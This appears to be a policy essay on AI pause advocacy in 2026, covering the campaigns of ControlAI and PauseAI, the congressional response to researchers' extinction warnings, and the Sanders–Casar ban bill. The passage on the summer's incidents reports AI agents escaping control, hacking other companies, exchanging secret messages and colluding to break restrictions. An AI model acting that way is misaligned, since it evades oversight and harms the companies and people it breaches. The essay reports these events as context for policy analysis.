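Neither text limits what its supporters may say about a pause, so any demand for silence would come from the people negotiating. Leicht wanted the early talks to be private. He suggested that organisations with commitments to allies could voice "mild alibi reservations" in public while telling congressional offices that they would not fight the deal. A group that wants a pause would be misleading both its allies and the public if it did this. If its negotiating partners won't let it say openly that the bill is not enough, it should count its silence as one of the concessions it is making.

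Given these answers, a pause advocate can endorse the RAISE Act while giving up almost nothing, though it doesn't deserve much of their time. The federal draft deserves a counter-offer. The simplest would be to let states go further than the federal rules, which Americans for Responsible Innovation and its allies asked for that September. If the sponsors refused, advocates could propose that preemption begin only once the Secretary of Commerce has issued binding standards, and end if a later secretary withdraws them. Someone who expects superintelligence in the late 2030s might then find national audits worth three years without new state laws, but someone who expects it before 2030 should probably still say no.

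## Keeping the issue alive between news events

An advocate who turns down a weak bill is betting that legislators will still care about AI when a better one comes along. Public attention rarely lasts that long without help. The best-known explanation is *Up and Down with Ecology*, a 1972 article by the American economist Anthony Downs, published when many Americans were worried about pollution.

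### Downs's cycle and AI since 2023

Downs described an issue-attention cycle with five stages:

1. The problem may already be serious, and some experts are worried, but the public hasn't noticed.
2. A dramatic event alarms people, who are also confident that society can solve the problem if it tries.
3. People learn what a solution would cost, including the loss of things that many of them enjoy.
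4. Interest falls as some people become discouraged, some avoid a frightening subject and others get bored. By then another issue is usually entering its second stage.
5. The issue gets only occasional bursts of attention, but the agencies and programmes that governments created during the second stage tend to survive.

He thought an issue was likely to go through this cycle if most people didn't suffer from the problem, if its causes also benefited many people or a powerful few, and if it didn't stay exciting. Extinction risk from AI closely fits the first two conditions, since nobody has suffered from it yet and the systems that create it are also useful. The third is less clear, because AI keeps producing news.

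Governments went through something like this cycle after the 2023 statements. Within eight months of the pause letter, Britain had hosted the Bletchley summit and announced an AI Safety Institute. Politicians then worried more about falling behind in AI. In February 2025, France hosted Bletchley's successor as the AI Action Summit, and Britain renamed its institute the AI Security Institute. The institute survived, as Downs would have expected.

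Most of the public never reached the second stage in 2023, judging by how few people searched for "AI extinction". Few legislators reached it either. In *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach*, lgonza found only one sitting legislator anywhere, the American congressman Ted Lieu, who had signed a statement on extinction risk from AI by the time ControlAI began briefing British politicians in December 2024.

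Attention rose again in 2025 and 2026 because of new events, including teenagers' deaths, break-ins by AI agents and warnings from Anthropic's own researchers. Downs's cycle has one main peak, but attention to AI will probably peak several times. Advocates can't schedule these peaks, but they can affect how far attention falls between them.

### What lasts after a peak

An issue keeps some attention if somebody has a job that depends on it. Organisations with paid staff keep working on it after reporters stop covering it, and a politician who has adopted the issue can raise it when it is out of the news. In February 2026, the Labour peer Luciana Berger asked the British government when superintelligence might arrive (Parallel Parliament, 2026). That July, *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat* (Ahmed, 2026) described her as still leading the push for the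 government to take it seriously.

Government bodies can also keep the issue alive between news events, but they make it easier for ministers to explain why they haven't passed a law. The AI Security Institute keeps officials thinking about dangerous AI. In Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a minister asked about AI legislation praises the institute and mentions a coming "regulation for growth Bill".

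Recurring dates help because journalists and campaigners can prepare for them. PauseAI built its first campaign across several countries around the 2026 AI summit in India. Twelve of its national groups took part, and supporters sent thousands of emails to representatives in 14 countries. Britain will hold the G20 presidency in 2027, which gives campaigners there another date to work towards. Laws can also create recurring dates by requiring annual public reports.

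Voters matter most to elected politicians, but they have to voice their concerns. A PauseAI volunteer in Australia recalls a politician's aide saying that no constituent had ever raised AI with their office, even though Australian surveys found widespread concern.

Advocates have tried three ways to keep this kind of attention. The ControlAI figures below come from lgonza, whose volunteer group works with ControlAI and let it comment on a draft. The PauseAI figures come from its leaders, da Rui and Fournes.

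| | Briefing legislators | Building a membership | Allying with people who have other grievances |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | About three ControlAI staff working on British legislators, out of 9 to 15 in total | Less than $600,000 for PauseAI since 2023 | Little money, but some control over the message |
| Result | 125 supporters in British legislatures, two debates, an amendment and a bill | Groups in more than 15 countries and about 200 volunteer applications a month | About half of the 300 people at a London march |
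| Main weakness | Few supporters have the power to change the law | Slow growth and insecure funding | Allies may leave once their own complaint is resolved, or pull the group towards it |

### Briefing legislators

ControlAI started without contacts in Parliament. Its staff wrote to politicians they had never met, explained the risk of extinction in private meetings, and asked each one to sign a public statement. About 48% of those who were not already supporters signed after a meeting. By 5 May 2026, the statement had 125 supporters. Of these, 93 were at Westminster, split almost evenly between the Commons and the Lords, and 32 were in the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures.

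The statement they signed is milder than ControlAI's own position. ControlAI's *Campaign Statement* first notes that Nobel laureates, AI scientists and company heads have called the risk of extinction a global priority, which a politician can accept without sharing their view. It then says that superintelligent systems "would compromise national and global security" and asks the government to deliver its promised "binding regulation on the most powerful AI systems". It doesn't mention a pause or a ban. lgonza considers the statement demanding to sign, which is fair for the sentence about security, but on regulation a Labour MP was only asking the government to keep a promise.

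ControlAI started with mild wording and was still able to ask for more later. In September 2026, more than 70 MPs and peers asked Prime Minister Andy Burnham to support a ban on superintelligence and to seek an international agreement during Britain's G20 presidency. They included 15 former ministers and a former head of the civil service (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). The group was about three-quarters the size of the one at Westminster that had signed the milder statement by May. The two groups may overlap only in part, and the summer's incidents may have changed some minds, but the stronger demand still found plenty of support.

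Compared with other British campaigns, ControlAI recruited quickly. It gained about 94 supporters a year. The People's Pledge, which campaigned for a referendum on EU membership, won over 87 MPs in about 12 months, with well-connected founders and a sympathetic press. Zero Hour, a small group promoting a climate bill, averaged about 45 parliamentarians a year. Meetings also seem to have worked far better than letters. ControlAI's subscribers sent more than 10,000 emails to British politicians, which produced an estimated five to ten signatures, or at least 1,000 emails for each one. (Letters may still make a politician more willing to accept a meeting.)

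The effect on law has been small. Two Lords debates followed in January 2026. In one, according to Parallel Parliament, a peer urged the government to publicly recognise superintelligence as an extinction threat and to champion an international ban. In March, a cross-party group of MPs tabled the amendment to the cybersecurity bill. It would let a minister order the shutdown of data centres or AI systems in an emergency, and require a report on what might cause such an emergency, including superintelligence.

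Alex Sobel's bill of 8 September went much further. According to Pinsent Masons, it would create new criminal offences, punishable by large fines or imprisonment, and require the government to seek a worldwide ban. Figueiredo's *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reports that the government refused to support the bill but was exploring narrower measures against national security risks. MLex's *UK proposed law to ban superintelligent AI published by campaign group* (2026) notes that MPs often propose bills like this to raise awareness. By that standard the bill succeeded, since it brought press coverage, the letter to Burnham and a second reading scheduled for 13 November.

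ControlAI struggles because the people it has persuaded have little power. In May, fewer than 50 of the 650 MPs supported it, and a British government with a majority controls most of what the Commons debates. Between late 2024 and the end of 2025, ministers held at least 530 recorded meetings about AI with the industry and its allies, and about one with ControlAI. By contrast, Friends of the Earth's Big Ask campaign, which led to the Climate Change Act of 2008, had the support of 412 MPs, about 200,000 people writing letters, and a staff of at least 120.

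Support in Parliament can also disappear at an election. The Conservative Environment Network had more than 130 MPs before the 2024 election and 49 afterwards. ControlAI's supporters come from many parties, and nearly half of those at Westminster sit in the Lords, where they never face an election. This makes the coalition more durable, but voters can't put pressure on the peers.

### Building a membership

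PauseAI is trying to supply the voters. Its spending since 2023 averages about $200,000 a year, and its chief executive says ControlAI's budget is about ten times as large. PauseAI is meant to stay ready for years, but in mid-2026 da Rui and Fournes wrote that its money would run out in October. It needed $300,000 a year just to keep the core team, 50% more than its past average, and about $1 million a year to grow as planned.

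The money has gone mainly into finding and training organisers, who then train others. PauseAI began as a volunteer network in which around twenty people shaped decisions on a chat server. It now has a small paid team and a federation of national groups. Only the French group supports itself. It has more than 100 paying members and its own staff, and it started ten new local groups in the first half of 2026.

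Members matter between news events because their friendships keep them involved. Da Rui and Fournes cite Doug McAdam's 1986 study of Freedom Summer, a dangerous civil rights campaign in Mississippi in 1964. All the applicants believed in the cause. Those who went were more likely than those who withdrew to know other participants and to have organised before, but strength of belief made much less difference.

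Members can also create news. In August 2025, PauseAI's British branch published an open letter, signed by about 60 politicians, accusing Google DeepMind of breaking its safety commitments. *TIME*'s article on the letter established that the company had not given the AI Security Institute access to its Gemini 2.5 Pro model before release. A couple of months later, Google gave the institute early access to Gemini 3 Pro. The letter may not have been the reason, but the campaign got coverage without waiting for an accident.

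The membership's growth rate is harder to determine. The British branch, which costs about £100,000 a year to run, says attendance at its protests doubles roughly every seven months. A commenter who left out Pull the Plug's half of the February 2026 march estimated PauseAI's turnout at about 20, 20, 40 and 150 across four protests in two and a half years. That still averages a doubling every ten months, although almost all of the growth came between the last two protests.

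If a group of 150 people doubled every seven months, PauseAI could bring 10,000 to a march in the second half of 2029. Doubling every ten months would take until early 2031. Neither date is much use to someone who expects superintelligence before 2030, unless events speed up recruitment.

PauseAI also has few members where companies build the most advanced systems. PauseAI US is a separate organisation, and PauseAI has no organised presence in Asia. PauseAI's leaders argue that countries such as Britain can help to convene talks on a treaty, as Britain did with the Bletchley summit. That is possible, but British MPs have no power to stop a training run in California.

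### Allying with people who have other grievances

The quickest way to gain numbers is to join people who are already angry. Unlike extinction campaigners, data-centre opponents can see the problem, have planning meetings to prepare for, and get a reminder of why they care with each electricity bill. In Downs's terms, enough people suffer from the problem to keep the issue alive. Groups concerned with present harms also bring members, as Pull the Plug did in London.

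These allies may want something different from a pause. A company can satisfy a town by building its data centre somewhere else, which doesn't slow AI development. Da Rui and Fournes are therefore cautious. They welcome people worried about jobs or other present harms, but avoid associating PauseAI with general hostility to AI, some of which they find inflammatory.

PauseAI has this mixture too. A founding director of PauseAI Australia estimated, in a reply to da Rui and Fournes, that about half of those who join are much less interested in extinction than in other complaints about AI. This is one organiser's impression, and it may not hold in other countries. But if it is roughly right, PauseAI can't treat its membership figures as a count of people who want to prevent extinction.

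Who stays in a group matters more than who joins, so an evenly split intake isn't necessarily a failure. Suppose 100 people join, 50 who care mainly about extinction and 50 who don't. If 30 of the first group and 15 of the second are still active a year later, two-thirds of the experienced members care mainly about extinction, and they will train the next recruits. If those numbers are reversed, only a third do, and the group will probably drift away from the issue.

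PauseAI uses several controls to keep its message consistent. Every national group adopts the same mission, public positions and code of conduct, which it may add to but not contradict. Local groups pass regional press requests to their national team, and the most important requests go to a central communications director. The central organisation can withdraw a group's right to use the name, and in mid-2026 it was still setting up control of the groups' websites and social media accounts. The name also helps because it states the main demand. When somebody raises data centres, the Australian organisers say they stick to the facts and bring the conversation back to extinction.

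These controls affect what members say in PauseAI's name, but not why people came. They also don't help if the leaders leave out extinction. Someone who attended the London march complained that PauseAI's speaker never mentioned it. The leaders claimed that people worried about present harms had come to support a pause during the discussion after the march. The attendee disputed this, saying that the organising groups had agreed on that demand beforehand and that people at each table just listed their concerns.

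Da Rui and Fournes name some warning signs, such as national groups straying from the shared message, journalists calling PauseAI Luddite, and supporters describing themselves as against technology. PauseAI could watch for all of these and still miss the omission in London. It could also count how many of its speeches and letters to politicians mention extinction, and track how many members of a local group keep coming after the council rejects the data centre they opposed. It could ask members whether they would accept a deal that protected jobs and capped electricity prices but let companies build superintelligence. If most said yes, the alliance would have failed at its main purpose, even if it had grown large.

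Leicht expected a movement to drift towards easier causes, but more skilled politicians could also take it over. One commenter on PauseAI's plans cited the Interstate Commerce Commission, which the United States created in 1887 to restrain the railways and which, by some accounts, the railways later used to limit competition. AI companies might likewise accept a pause that exempted their own "safety research". PauseAI's leaders answer that a clear demand, well-drafted policy and trained members would make this harder, though members would still need to check any pause for exemptions.

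### Repeated alarms and missed dates

People who hear constant warnings may stop listening even if every warning is accurate. If a warning turns out to be wrong, they also have a reason to doubt the next one.

Weather warnings provide some evidence on the effects of false alarms. The economists Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter reported in 2009 that American tornadoes killed more people in places where a larger share of past warnings had been false. An increase of one standard deviation in that share was associated with 12 to 29% more expected deaths. However, Kirstin Dow and Susan Cutter found in 1998 that false alarms did little to discourage people in South Carolina from evacuating for later hurricanes. This may be because everyone could see that the hurricanes were real and had hit somewhere else. If so, people will be more likely to keep believing warnings about AI after a predicted date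 passes if they have seen actual incidents.

Campaigners who repeat a date for superintelligence risk having it used against them if it passes. The minister who answered Berger said that some experts believed AI could exceed human capabilities by 2030, and ControlAI also thinks superintelligence could arrive before then. Both used the word "could", but opponents are unlikely to remember that in 2031. Critics of environmental campaigners still bring up Paul Ehrlich's prediction in *The Population Bomb* (1968) that hundreds of millions of people would starve to death in the 1970s.

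Some of the lost credibility is fair. Suppose an advocate puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 20% a year, a sceptic puts it at 2%, and a senator thinks each is equally likely to be right. After three years without a catastrophe, the senator should give the advocate about a 35% chance of being right, down from 50%. If the advocate had instead said that a catastrophe was certain within three years, that chance would be zero. An honest forecaster who gives a probability can therefore lose some credibility and still be worth hearing.

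It also helps to state the danger separately from any forecast of when it will arrive. "AI will kill everyone by 2030" will be proved false if 2030 passes without a catastrophe. A campaign could instead say, "There may be a one in four chance that somebody builds superintelligence by the end of 2030, and nobody yet knows how to control it." Even if nobody builds superintelligence by then, the second half of that sentence remains true until the control problem is solved. The statement that ControlAI's supporters signed has no date, so a missed deadline can't discredit it.

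Advocates can earn credibility by forecasting smaller events that come before a catastrophe, such as an AI agent running on stolen computers for a month without help. They should publish each forecast in advance, say what would count as a miss, and admit any misses. They also need to leave room for stronger warnings if the danger grows. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists gets coverage every January by setting its Doomsday Clock, which is a good use of a recurring date, but the clock has stood at two minutes to midnight or less since 2018, leaving little room to signal greater danger. Similarly, if campaigners call every new model an emergency, they will have no stronger warning to give when a model is more dangerous than the others.

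A busy legislator can always put off a warning without a date until next year. Advocates can solve this by attaching a deadline to the policy instead. If a register of AI chips takes two years to set up and untracked chips are already on sale, legislators have a reason to pass the law this session, whether superintelligence is four years away or fifteen.

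## Acting when attention surges

In September 2026, employees of a leading AI company said in public that AI might kill everyone, which gave American legislators a reason to hurry. Within about two weeks, Congress had received a bill to ban superintelligence and a letter from 20 organisations asking for binding safety standards, and senators from both parties were negotiating a third proposal. None of the three proposals had become law by early December.

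### The summer's incidents

Attention had been building since July. According to the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had all acknowledged that their AI systems had escaped human control and hacked into other companies. In one case, more than 1,000 AI agents at OpenAI got onto the internet on their own, exchanged tens of thousands of secret messages, and worked together to break the company's restrictions, and OpenAI took nearly two weeks to notice. Sanders had a strong incentive to pick the most alarming details, but supporters of much milder bills cited the same incidents.

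On 28 July, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published an open letter called *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build tools for controlling the pace of automated AI development, in which AI systems do much of the research. The request was modest, because having the tools would not commit anyone to slowing down. But both a conditional pause and MIRI's treaty would need such tools.

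The letter did not change the focus of the AI debate in Washington. Much of that debate was still about data centres and electricity bills until the second weekend of September, according to *Thune sees role for Congress on AI* (Kight, Nichols and Santaliz, 2026).

### Coxon's warning

On 8 September, Jacob Coxon warned on X that AI developers "earnestly believe that it could kill us all" before the end of the decade. Coxon had resigned from Anthropic after four months as a researcher, giving up his equity to raise the alarm. *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (Solender, 2026) also quotes replies from two current employees. Evan Hubinger wrote that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!" Samuel Marks wrote that extinction could happen in the next few years.

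The replies mattered more than the original post because colleagues who still worked for the company confirmed what the researcher said. Someone who leaves after four months may have misunderstood his colleagues. Common Dreams quotes Marks as saying they carry on because of "a mixture of commercial incentives" and the belief that less responsible developers would otherwise get there first. If that is right, companies will slow down only under a rule that binds all of them. The argument supports mandatory standards as well as a pause.

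Dozens of members of Congress, most of them Democrats, called for urgent action. Anna Paulina Luna, a Republican from Florida, wanted a special session on AI. Hakeem Jeffries, who leads the House Democrats, called for slowing "the pace of development". A few days later he cited Lori Trahan's bill as an example of his party's work, though it would not directly slow development. Nathaniel Moran, a Republican from Texas, answered that the country needs AI to flourish and that policy should be deliberate.

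The top Democrat on a House committee told Solender anonymously that Coxon was wrong and that anyone who brings such extreme predictions "usually undermines their credibility". Critics of popular campaigns expect this reaction, and the view is probably more common than this one comment suggests, because few Democrats would have said so on the record that week. But someone who rejects the warning can still support a small measure for convenience. The same lawmaker agreed that Congress needs to understand AI better and supported a select committee on it, mainly to save other committees' staff the work of learning the subject.

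The warning came at a bad time for legislation. The House had four working days left before a six-week recess that would last until after the election. Its Republican leaders planned to use them for a bill on data centres and electricity costs. Members who wanted to respond quickly could only promote bills that already existed, and Solender (2026), in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*, lists several that gained new life:

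- Ted Lieu and Moran's bill to require a "kill switch" in AI systems
- Trahan and Jay Obernolte's FRONTIER Act
- Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal's bill for federal testing

Hawley and Blumenthal asked congressional leaders for a vote, writing that the summer's hacking incidents had "removed lingering doubts" about what AI agents could do. None of the three pairs had to start drafting in September. This is the best practical argument for working on bills when few people are paying attention.

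### The bill to ban superintelligence

Sanders and Greg Casar announced their bill on 3 September, five days before Coxon's post, so the warning didn't prompt it. Axios called Sanders the first prominent American politician to seek an outright ban on superintelligence. But the sponsors didn't release the bill's text until 23 September, after the House's last scheduled week before the election.

According to *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026), the pause would begin at once and cover systems trained with 10²⁵ or more operations. That is ten times the level at which MIRI's draft treaty would ban training. A new cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence would write safety rules. Developers would then need a charter from the department, and would have to submit their plans before starting work and get its approval before releasing a system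 to the public.

The ban on superintelligence would be permanent. Violators could face up to 20 years in prison, and companies could face what the sponsors call a "corporate death penalty". The bill would also ban systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics". Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) lists these characteristics as the ability to help design weapons of mass destruction, deceive humans, or modify their own functions.

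The way the bill ends its pause could cause trouble for its supporters. The pause ends once the department is fully staffed and has clear rules, whether or not anyone has shown that going further is safe. A president who disliked the law could end the pause sooner by quickly filling the department with people who wrote weak rules, and one who wanted a longer pause could leave posts empty.

The other is the definition of superintelligence. Sanders and Casar's *Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* includes any system that can "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. Most definitions require a system to be better than people, and matching them is closer to what the industry calls artificial general intelligence, or AGI. On the day the sponsors announced the bill, OpenAI released its Astra model, which its president said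 might be powerful enough to count as AGI. On a literal reading, the ban might therefore cover a product already on sale. Casar said the bill would not pause all AI systems and spoke warmly of medical breakthroughs, but opponents could easily use the word "match" to argue that the ban is broader than he says.

The bill had some unusual supporters. The Associated Press reported that several current employees of leading AI companies had endorsed it, including Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, and Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind. Scholz, speaking for himself, called an existential catastrophe the "most likely outcome" of the current path. Food & Water Watch, an environmental group that opposes data centres, also campaigned for the bill. The form letter to Congress in its *Ban Artificial Superintelligence* opens with the risk of extinction and mentions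 data centres only later, although pause campaigners worry about losing the extinction message in alliances with groups that have other grievances.

The think tank ITIF (2026) called the ban "a profound mistake" that would give up medical advances and reduced costs for families. Casar acknowledged another objection, which he said came partly from the technology industry, that the United States should not pause without an international agreement. The bill requires the government to seek one, but the domestic pause would take effect whether or not one had been reached. Leicht had warned about this sequence in the spring. Sanders responded to the objection by saying that Ronald Reagan had negotiated with Gorbachev and that Trump could do the same with Xi Jinping, who was visiting Washington that week.

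### The Senate talks

The smaller measure with the best chance was a bill by John Thune, the Senate's Republican leader, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat. It built on a bill of theirs that a committee had approved in the previous Congress. Negotiators were discussing a duty of care, under which developers would have to take reasonable steps to prevent harm. The Secretary of Commerce would be able to demand proof of this, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026). Stan (2026) reports in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that the draft also included a power to block unsafe models and would override state AI laws.

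The two strongest parts of SB 1047, the California bill that Newsom vetoed in 2024, were a duty of care and a ban on unsafe releases. Two years later, Thune, the Republican leader of the Senate, was negotiating over similar provisions, though he had not come to support the pause. On 14 September, he called for a "light touch" and, when asked about existential risk, said that some people always talk about the worst case.

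Bipartisan Senate talks on an AI safety bill gained momentum and then stalled within three weeks. On 10 September, *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported that senators might introduce the bill the following week. A day later, *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* (Gold, 2026) described a "rocky road ahead". By 16 September, the window for action before the election was "essentially shut", according to *Congress’ AI safety window is closing* (Everett and Gold, 2026). On 29 September, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported that it was unclear whether senators could even introduce a bill in time.

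Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) gives several reasons for the difficulty. Only one concerns the bill's strength. Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, thought the approach too light and opposed overriding state laws with a weak federal standard. John Barrasso, the second-ranking Republican, cited a lack of time and other priorities. A week after Coxon's post, several Republican senators said they had not discussed AI regulation in any depth at their weekly policy lunch. President Trump called the warnings a "hoax", and the House was about to leave.

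### The coalition letter

On 16 September, Americans for Responsible Innovation and 19 other organisations wrote to the Senate's leaders to influence these talks. They demanded binding government standards, independent audits and no weakening of state laws. The draft conflicted with at least the last of these demands, because it would override state laws.

| | Sanders–Casar bill | Thune–Klobuchar draft | Coalition letter |
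|---|---|---|---|
| Training more capable models | Pause above 10²⁵ operations until a new department has rules, then charters | Developers must take reasonable steps to prevent harm | Binding government standards |
| Superintelligence | Permanent ban | No ban reported | No ban requested |
| Check on dangerous models | Approval before public release | Power to block unsafe models | Mandatory independent audits |
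| State AI laws | Not the subject of the dispute | Would override them | States may go further |

In the letter published by ARI (2026), the groups argued for auditing models before companies use them internally, as well as before release, because, they wrote, AI companies had not been fully open about loss-of-control incidents with unreleased models. The March data-centre bill might not have covered such models.

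Consumer Reports, Common Cause and the Institute for Family Studies signed a statement that AI plausibly poses an existential risk, alongside specialist groups such as Encode and the Center for AI Safety Action Fund. That claim, which had needed a statement of its own to become respectable in 2023, was now used to justify an audit requirement. This is the clearest example from the autumn of advocates keeping extinction in view while asking for something smaller, and nothing suggests that they lost a signatory they needed by doing so.

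### Who backed both

Many of the people involved supported both aims, but it is harder to find anyone who endorsed both the letter and the Sanders–Casar bill. Neither the Associated Press nor Roll Call named an organisation that had done both when reporting the bill's launch. Food & Water Watch did not sign the letter.

The Future of Life Institute came closest to backing both, since it signed the letter and already wanted a prohibition on superintelligence. Malo Bourgon of MIRI, which wants a global treaty, signed the letter as an individual, as did Daniel Kokotajlo.

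The Alliance for Secure AI signed the letter but declined to endorse the ban. Its chief executive, Brendan Steinhauser, said that Sanders and Casar "deserve credit for taking superintelligence seriously" but that a "more measured approach" was necessary. Three weeks earlier he had called for an enforceable deal between Trump and Xi to end reckless competition, so he evidently took the danger seriously. This is a useful way for a moderate group to respond to a radical bill. The Alliance withheld its support without ridiculing the concern behind the bill, unlike the Democratic senators who had dismissed the data-centre moratorium in March.

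Sanders, Trahan and Steve Bannon spoke at a conference in Washington on 15 September. Trahan told the audience that her bill should "just be the start".

### The White House Accord

On 23 September, Thune told Kight that President Trump was "not really dug in" against AI guardrails (Kight, *Thune believes Trump is willing to listen on AI guardrails*, 2026). Six days later, Trump and AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. On 3 December, the White House announced that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX would set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month (Reuters, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, 2026). Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

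The Accord was a real change for a president who had called the danger a hoax two weeks before signing it. It also promised outside audits sooner than any bill could have delivered them. But the companies will hire their auditors a month before the deadline for the standards, and the commitments are voluntary, so a company can break them without breaking the law. Two weeks before the Accord, the coalition had written that voluntary transparency discloses only what companies allow, and it had asked for mandatory, independent audits.

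Casar had made a similar point at the bill's launch, saying that commitments based on a company's own tolerance for risk are "not how this works in any other industry". The sponsors also had a list of earlier promises: Meta had said it would stop development if a system became too dangerous, OpenAI that it would "halt further development", and Anthropic that it would pause. Sanders's office presented the bill as a way to hold the companies to these promises.

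The Accord could reduce pressure for a law. House Speaker Mike Johnson was already arguing in September that the companies "can self-police", and signed commitments make that easier to argue. It could also help a later law, since legislators find it easier to require what companies already do. The first audits will give some indication of which effect is stronger. Serious published findings that nobody can act on would strengthen the case for binding rules, but if the auditors publish nothing, legislators may assume that the problem is being dealt with.

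A smaller problem is that the Accord's name may confuse voters. Trump had told the United Nations that he would rename artificial intelligence "super intelligence", and an executive order on the day of the signing directed federal agencies to use the new term for all AI. The law firm Arnold & Porter explains in *What's In A Name?* (2026) that the legal definition did not change, but a voter who hears that Sanders wants to ban superintelligence may now think he wants to ban ChatGPT. Pollsters who ask about superintelligence will need to define it in the question, or their results from before and after September won't be comparable.

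### Amodei's plan

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier* a few days after Coxon's post. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI supported his call to slow down. Basu (2026) reports in *Washington's AI paralysis* that Mike Rogers, a Trump ally and the Republican Senate nominee in Michigan, said the warning had convinced him that "we must slow down development". His Democratic opponent had demanded a pause, so both candidates in a swing state now favoured slowing down.

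In November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) gave the details: mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, and evaluators working inside the companies. Governments could block risky training, which would amount to a conditional pause. Developers might also have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

Suppose a company takes six months to build each generation of models and the rule adds a three-month wait. The company would go from two generations a year to about 1.3. If AI systems doing the research later cut the six months to two, it would build six generations a year without the rule and 2.4 with it. The rule therefore slows development by a larger proportion as AI speeds it up, but the company would still be moving faster than it was before AI did the research.

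Pause advocates disagree at roughly this point. Sanders answered the industry's September calls by saying that someone racing towards a cliff should hit the brakes, not "just ease up on the gas pedal". If nobody knows how to control superintelligence, delaying it by a year helps only if somebody solves that problem in the extra year. Sanders also objected to letting "a handful of Big Tech CEOs write their own rules". In its form letter, Food & Water Watch complains that the executives now issuing warnings are the ones who have been pushing AI development.

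Amodei opposes a general pause, but Newsweek reports that he would be open to one that was verifiable and "truly global", including China, which he thinks is unlikely. In the meantime, he wants democracies to regulate their own companies while slowing China down through limits on chip exports, tighter security at AI companies, and action against distillation (training a model on the outputs of a stronger one). MIRI's treaty would start with a deal between the United States and China. The more the United States slowed China down without its consent, the harder that deal might be to negotiate, although China might also have more reason to want one.

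### The charge of regulatory capture

Regulatory capture happens when an industry gains control of the rules meant to restrain it. Basu reports that Trump's allies in Silicon Valley saw the September warnings as a ploy by the leading companies to lock in favourable rules. David Sacks, Trump's former chief adviser on AI, told the companies to slow themselves down if they were worried. In Axios's *AI leaders beg* (2026), he calls the November plan "regulatory capture".

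The charge has some basis, because assessments and resident evaluators cost a small company proportionally more than a large one, so the leaders could gain from rules that their challengers can barely afford. But a power to block risky training would apply first to the companies with the most capable models, and a mandatory wait would probably hurt the leader most, because the others could use the time to catch up. Trump had also argued in September that strong regulation would bankrupt the companies asking for it, which contradicts Sacks's charge if both men mean the same rules.

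Sacks's suggestion that companies slow themselves down also doesn't address Marks's explanation, because a company that stops alone gives up its place to a competitor it trusts less. Amodei may well be sincere about the danger and still draft rules that suit Anthropic, so advocates should examine the text of the rules rather than try to determine his motives.

Thomas Massie, an outgoing Republican congressman, made the complaint more generally, saying that technology executives write their own regulations and fund politicians, and that Congress would never "bite the hand that feeds it". The complaint applies to small laws at least as much as to a pause. If the companies can weaken an audit bill, they can also get an exemption from a moratorium.

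### After the midterms

The Democrats won control of both chambers in November and will take over in January 2027. In September, many of them had said AI safety was a matter for the new Congress. All the bills from the old Congress, including the ban, will lapse, so every sponsor will have to start again.

A majority won't be enough to pass a pause or a strong safety law, because most bills need 60 votes in the Senate and Trump can veto whatever passes. Basu predicted before the election that this would make agreement on federal regulation almost unimaginable until early 2029, whoever won. The Accord suggests that Trump is more flexible than this prediction implies, but so far only about promises he can oversee himself.

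The politicians who acted in December took different positions. Elissa Slotkin called for a pause on the most advanced models and for a joint congressional committee. The new House AI Safety and Innovation Caucus rejected a ban. Its founders are two Democrats, George Whitesides and Don Beyer, and Nathaniel Moran, the Republican who had asked in September for AI to flourish. According to Newsweek, the caucus would be the first in Congress specifically about the safety and security of advanced AI. A caucus has no power over legislation, but this one gives advocates a few members from both parties who have committed to the subject.

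A select committee could do more. Lieu has proposed one to House Democratic leaders, and Ruben Gallego wants one in the Senate with subpoena power. Either chamber can create one by its own vote, so the president could not stop it. The committee could make companies answer questions about incidents and internal models, and its hearings would give reporters something to cover in quieter months. Some House members dislike the idea because it would take work from existing committees. A select committee may still be the easiest useful step for the new majority, and both a pause campaigner and the Democrat who thought Coxon was wrong could support it.

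State governments acted faster. Ten days after Coxon's post, Newsom signed an executive order to speed up a California law that calls for independent oversight of AI companies. An advocate with one week of public attention may get more from a governor than from Congress.

### Whether the demand for a pause helped

Some evidence suggests that the demand for a pause helped the smaller measures. Whitesides presents his caucus as an alternative to both doing nothing and banning AI, and that contrast works only if somebody is asking for a ban. The Senate draft had stronger provisions than the laws California and New York had passed. Solender found that smaller bills gained attention the same week Sanders was promoting his.

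There are also signs that the pause demand did harm. When Johnson explained why Congress should leave the companies alone, he said that "we cannot have a moratorium" because the United States would lose its edge over China. He was using an argument against the strongest proposal to defend having no new rules at all. If other Republicans came to assume that any mention of safety meant a moratorium, the pause demand would have made an audit bill harder to pass.

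But most of the reasons people gave for their actions had nothing to do with the pause. Hawley and Blumenthal cited the hacking incidents, the coalition cited the incidents and the whistleblowers, and Rogers cited Amodei. On the other side, Cantwell thought the Senate bill was too weak, Barrasso was short of time, and Trump dismissed the whole danger. Politicians do not always give their real reasons, but the agreement among them is some evidence that the pause was not their main reason.

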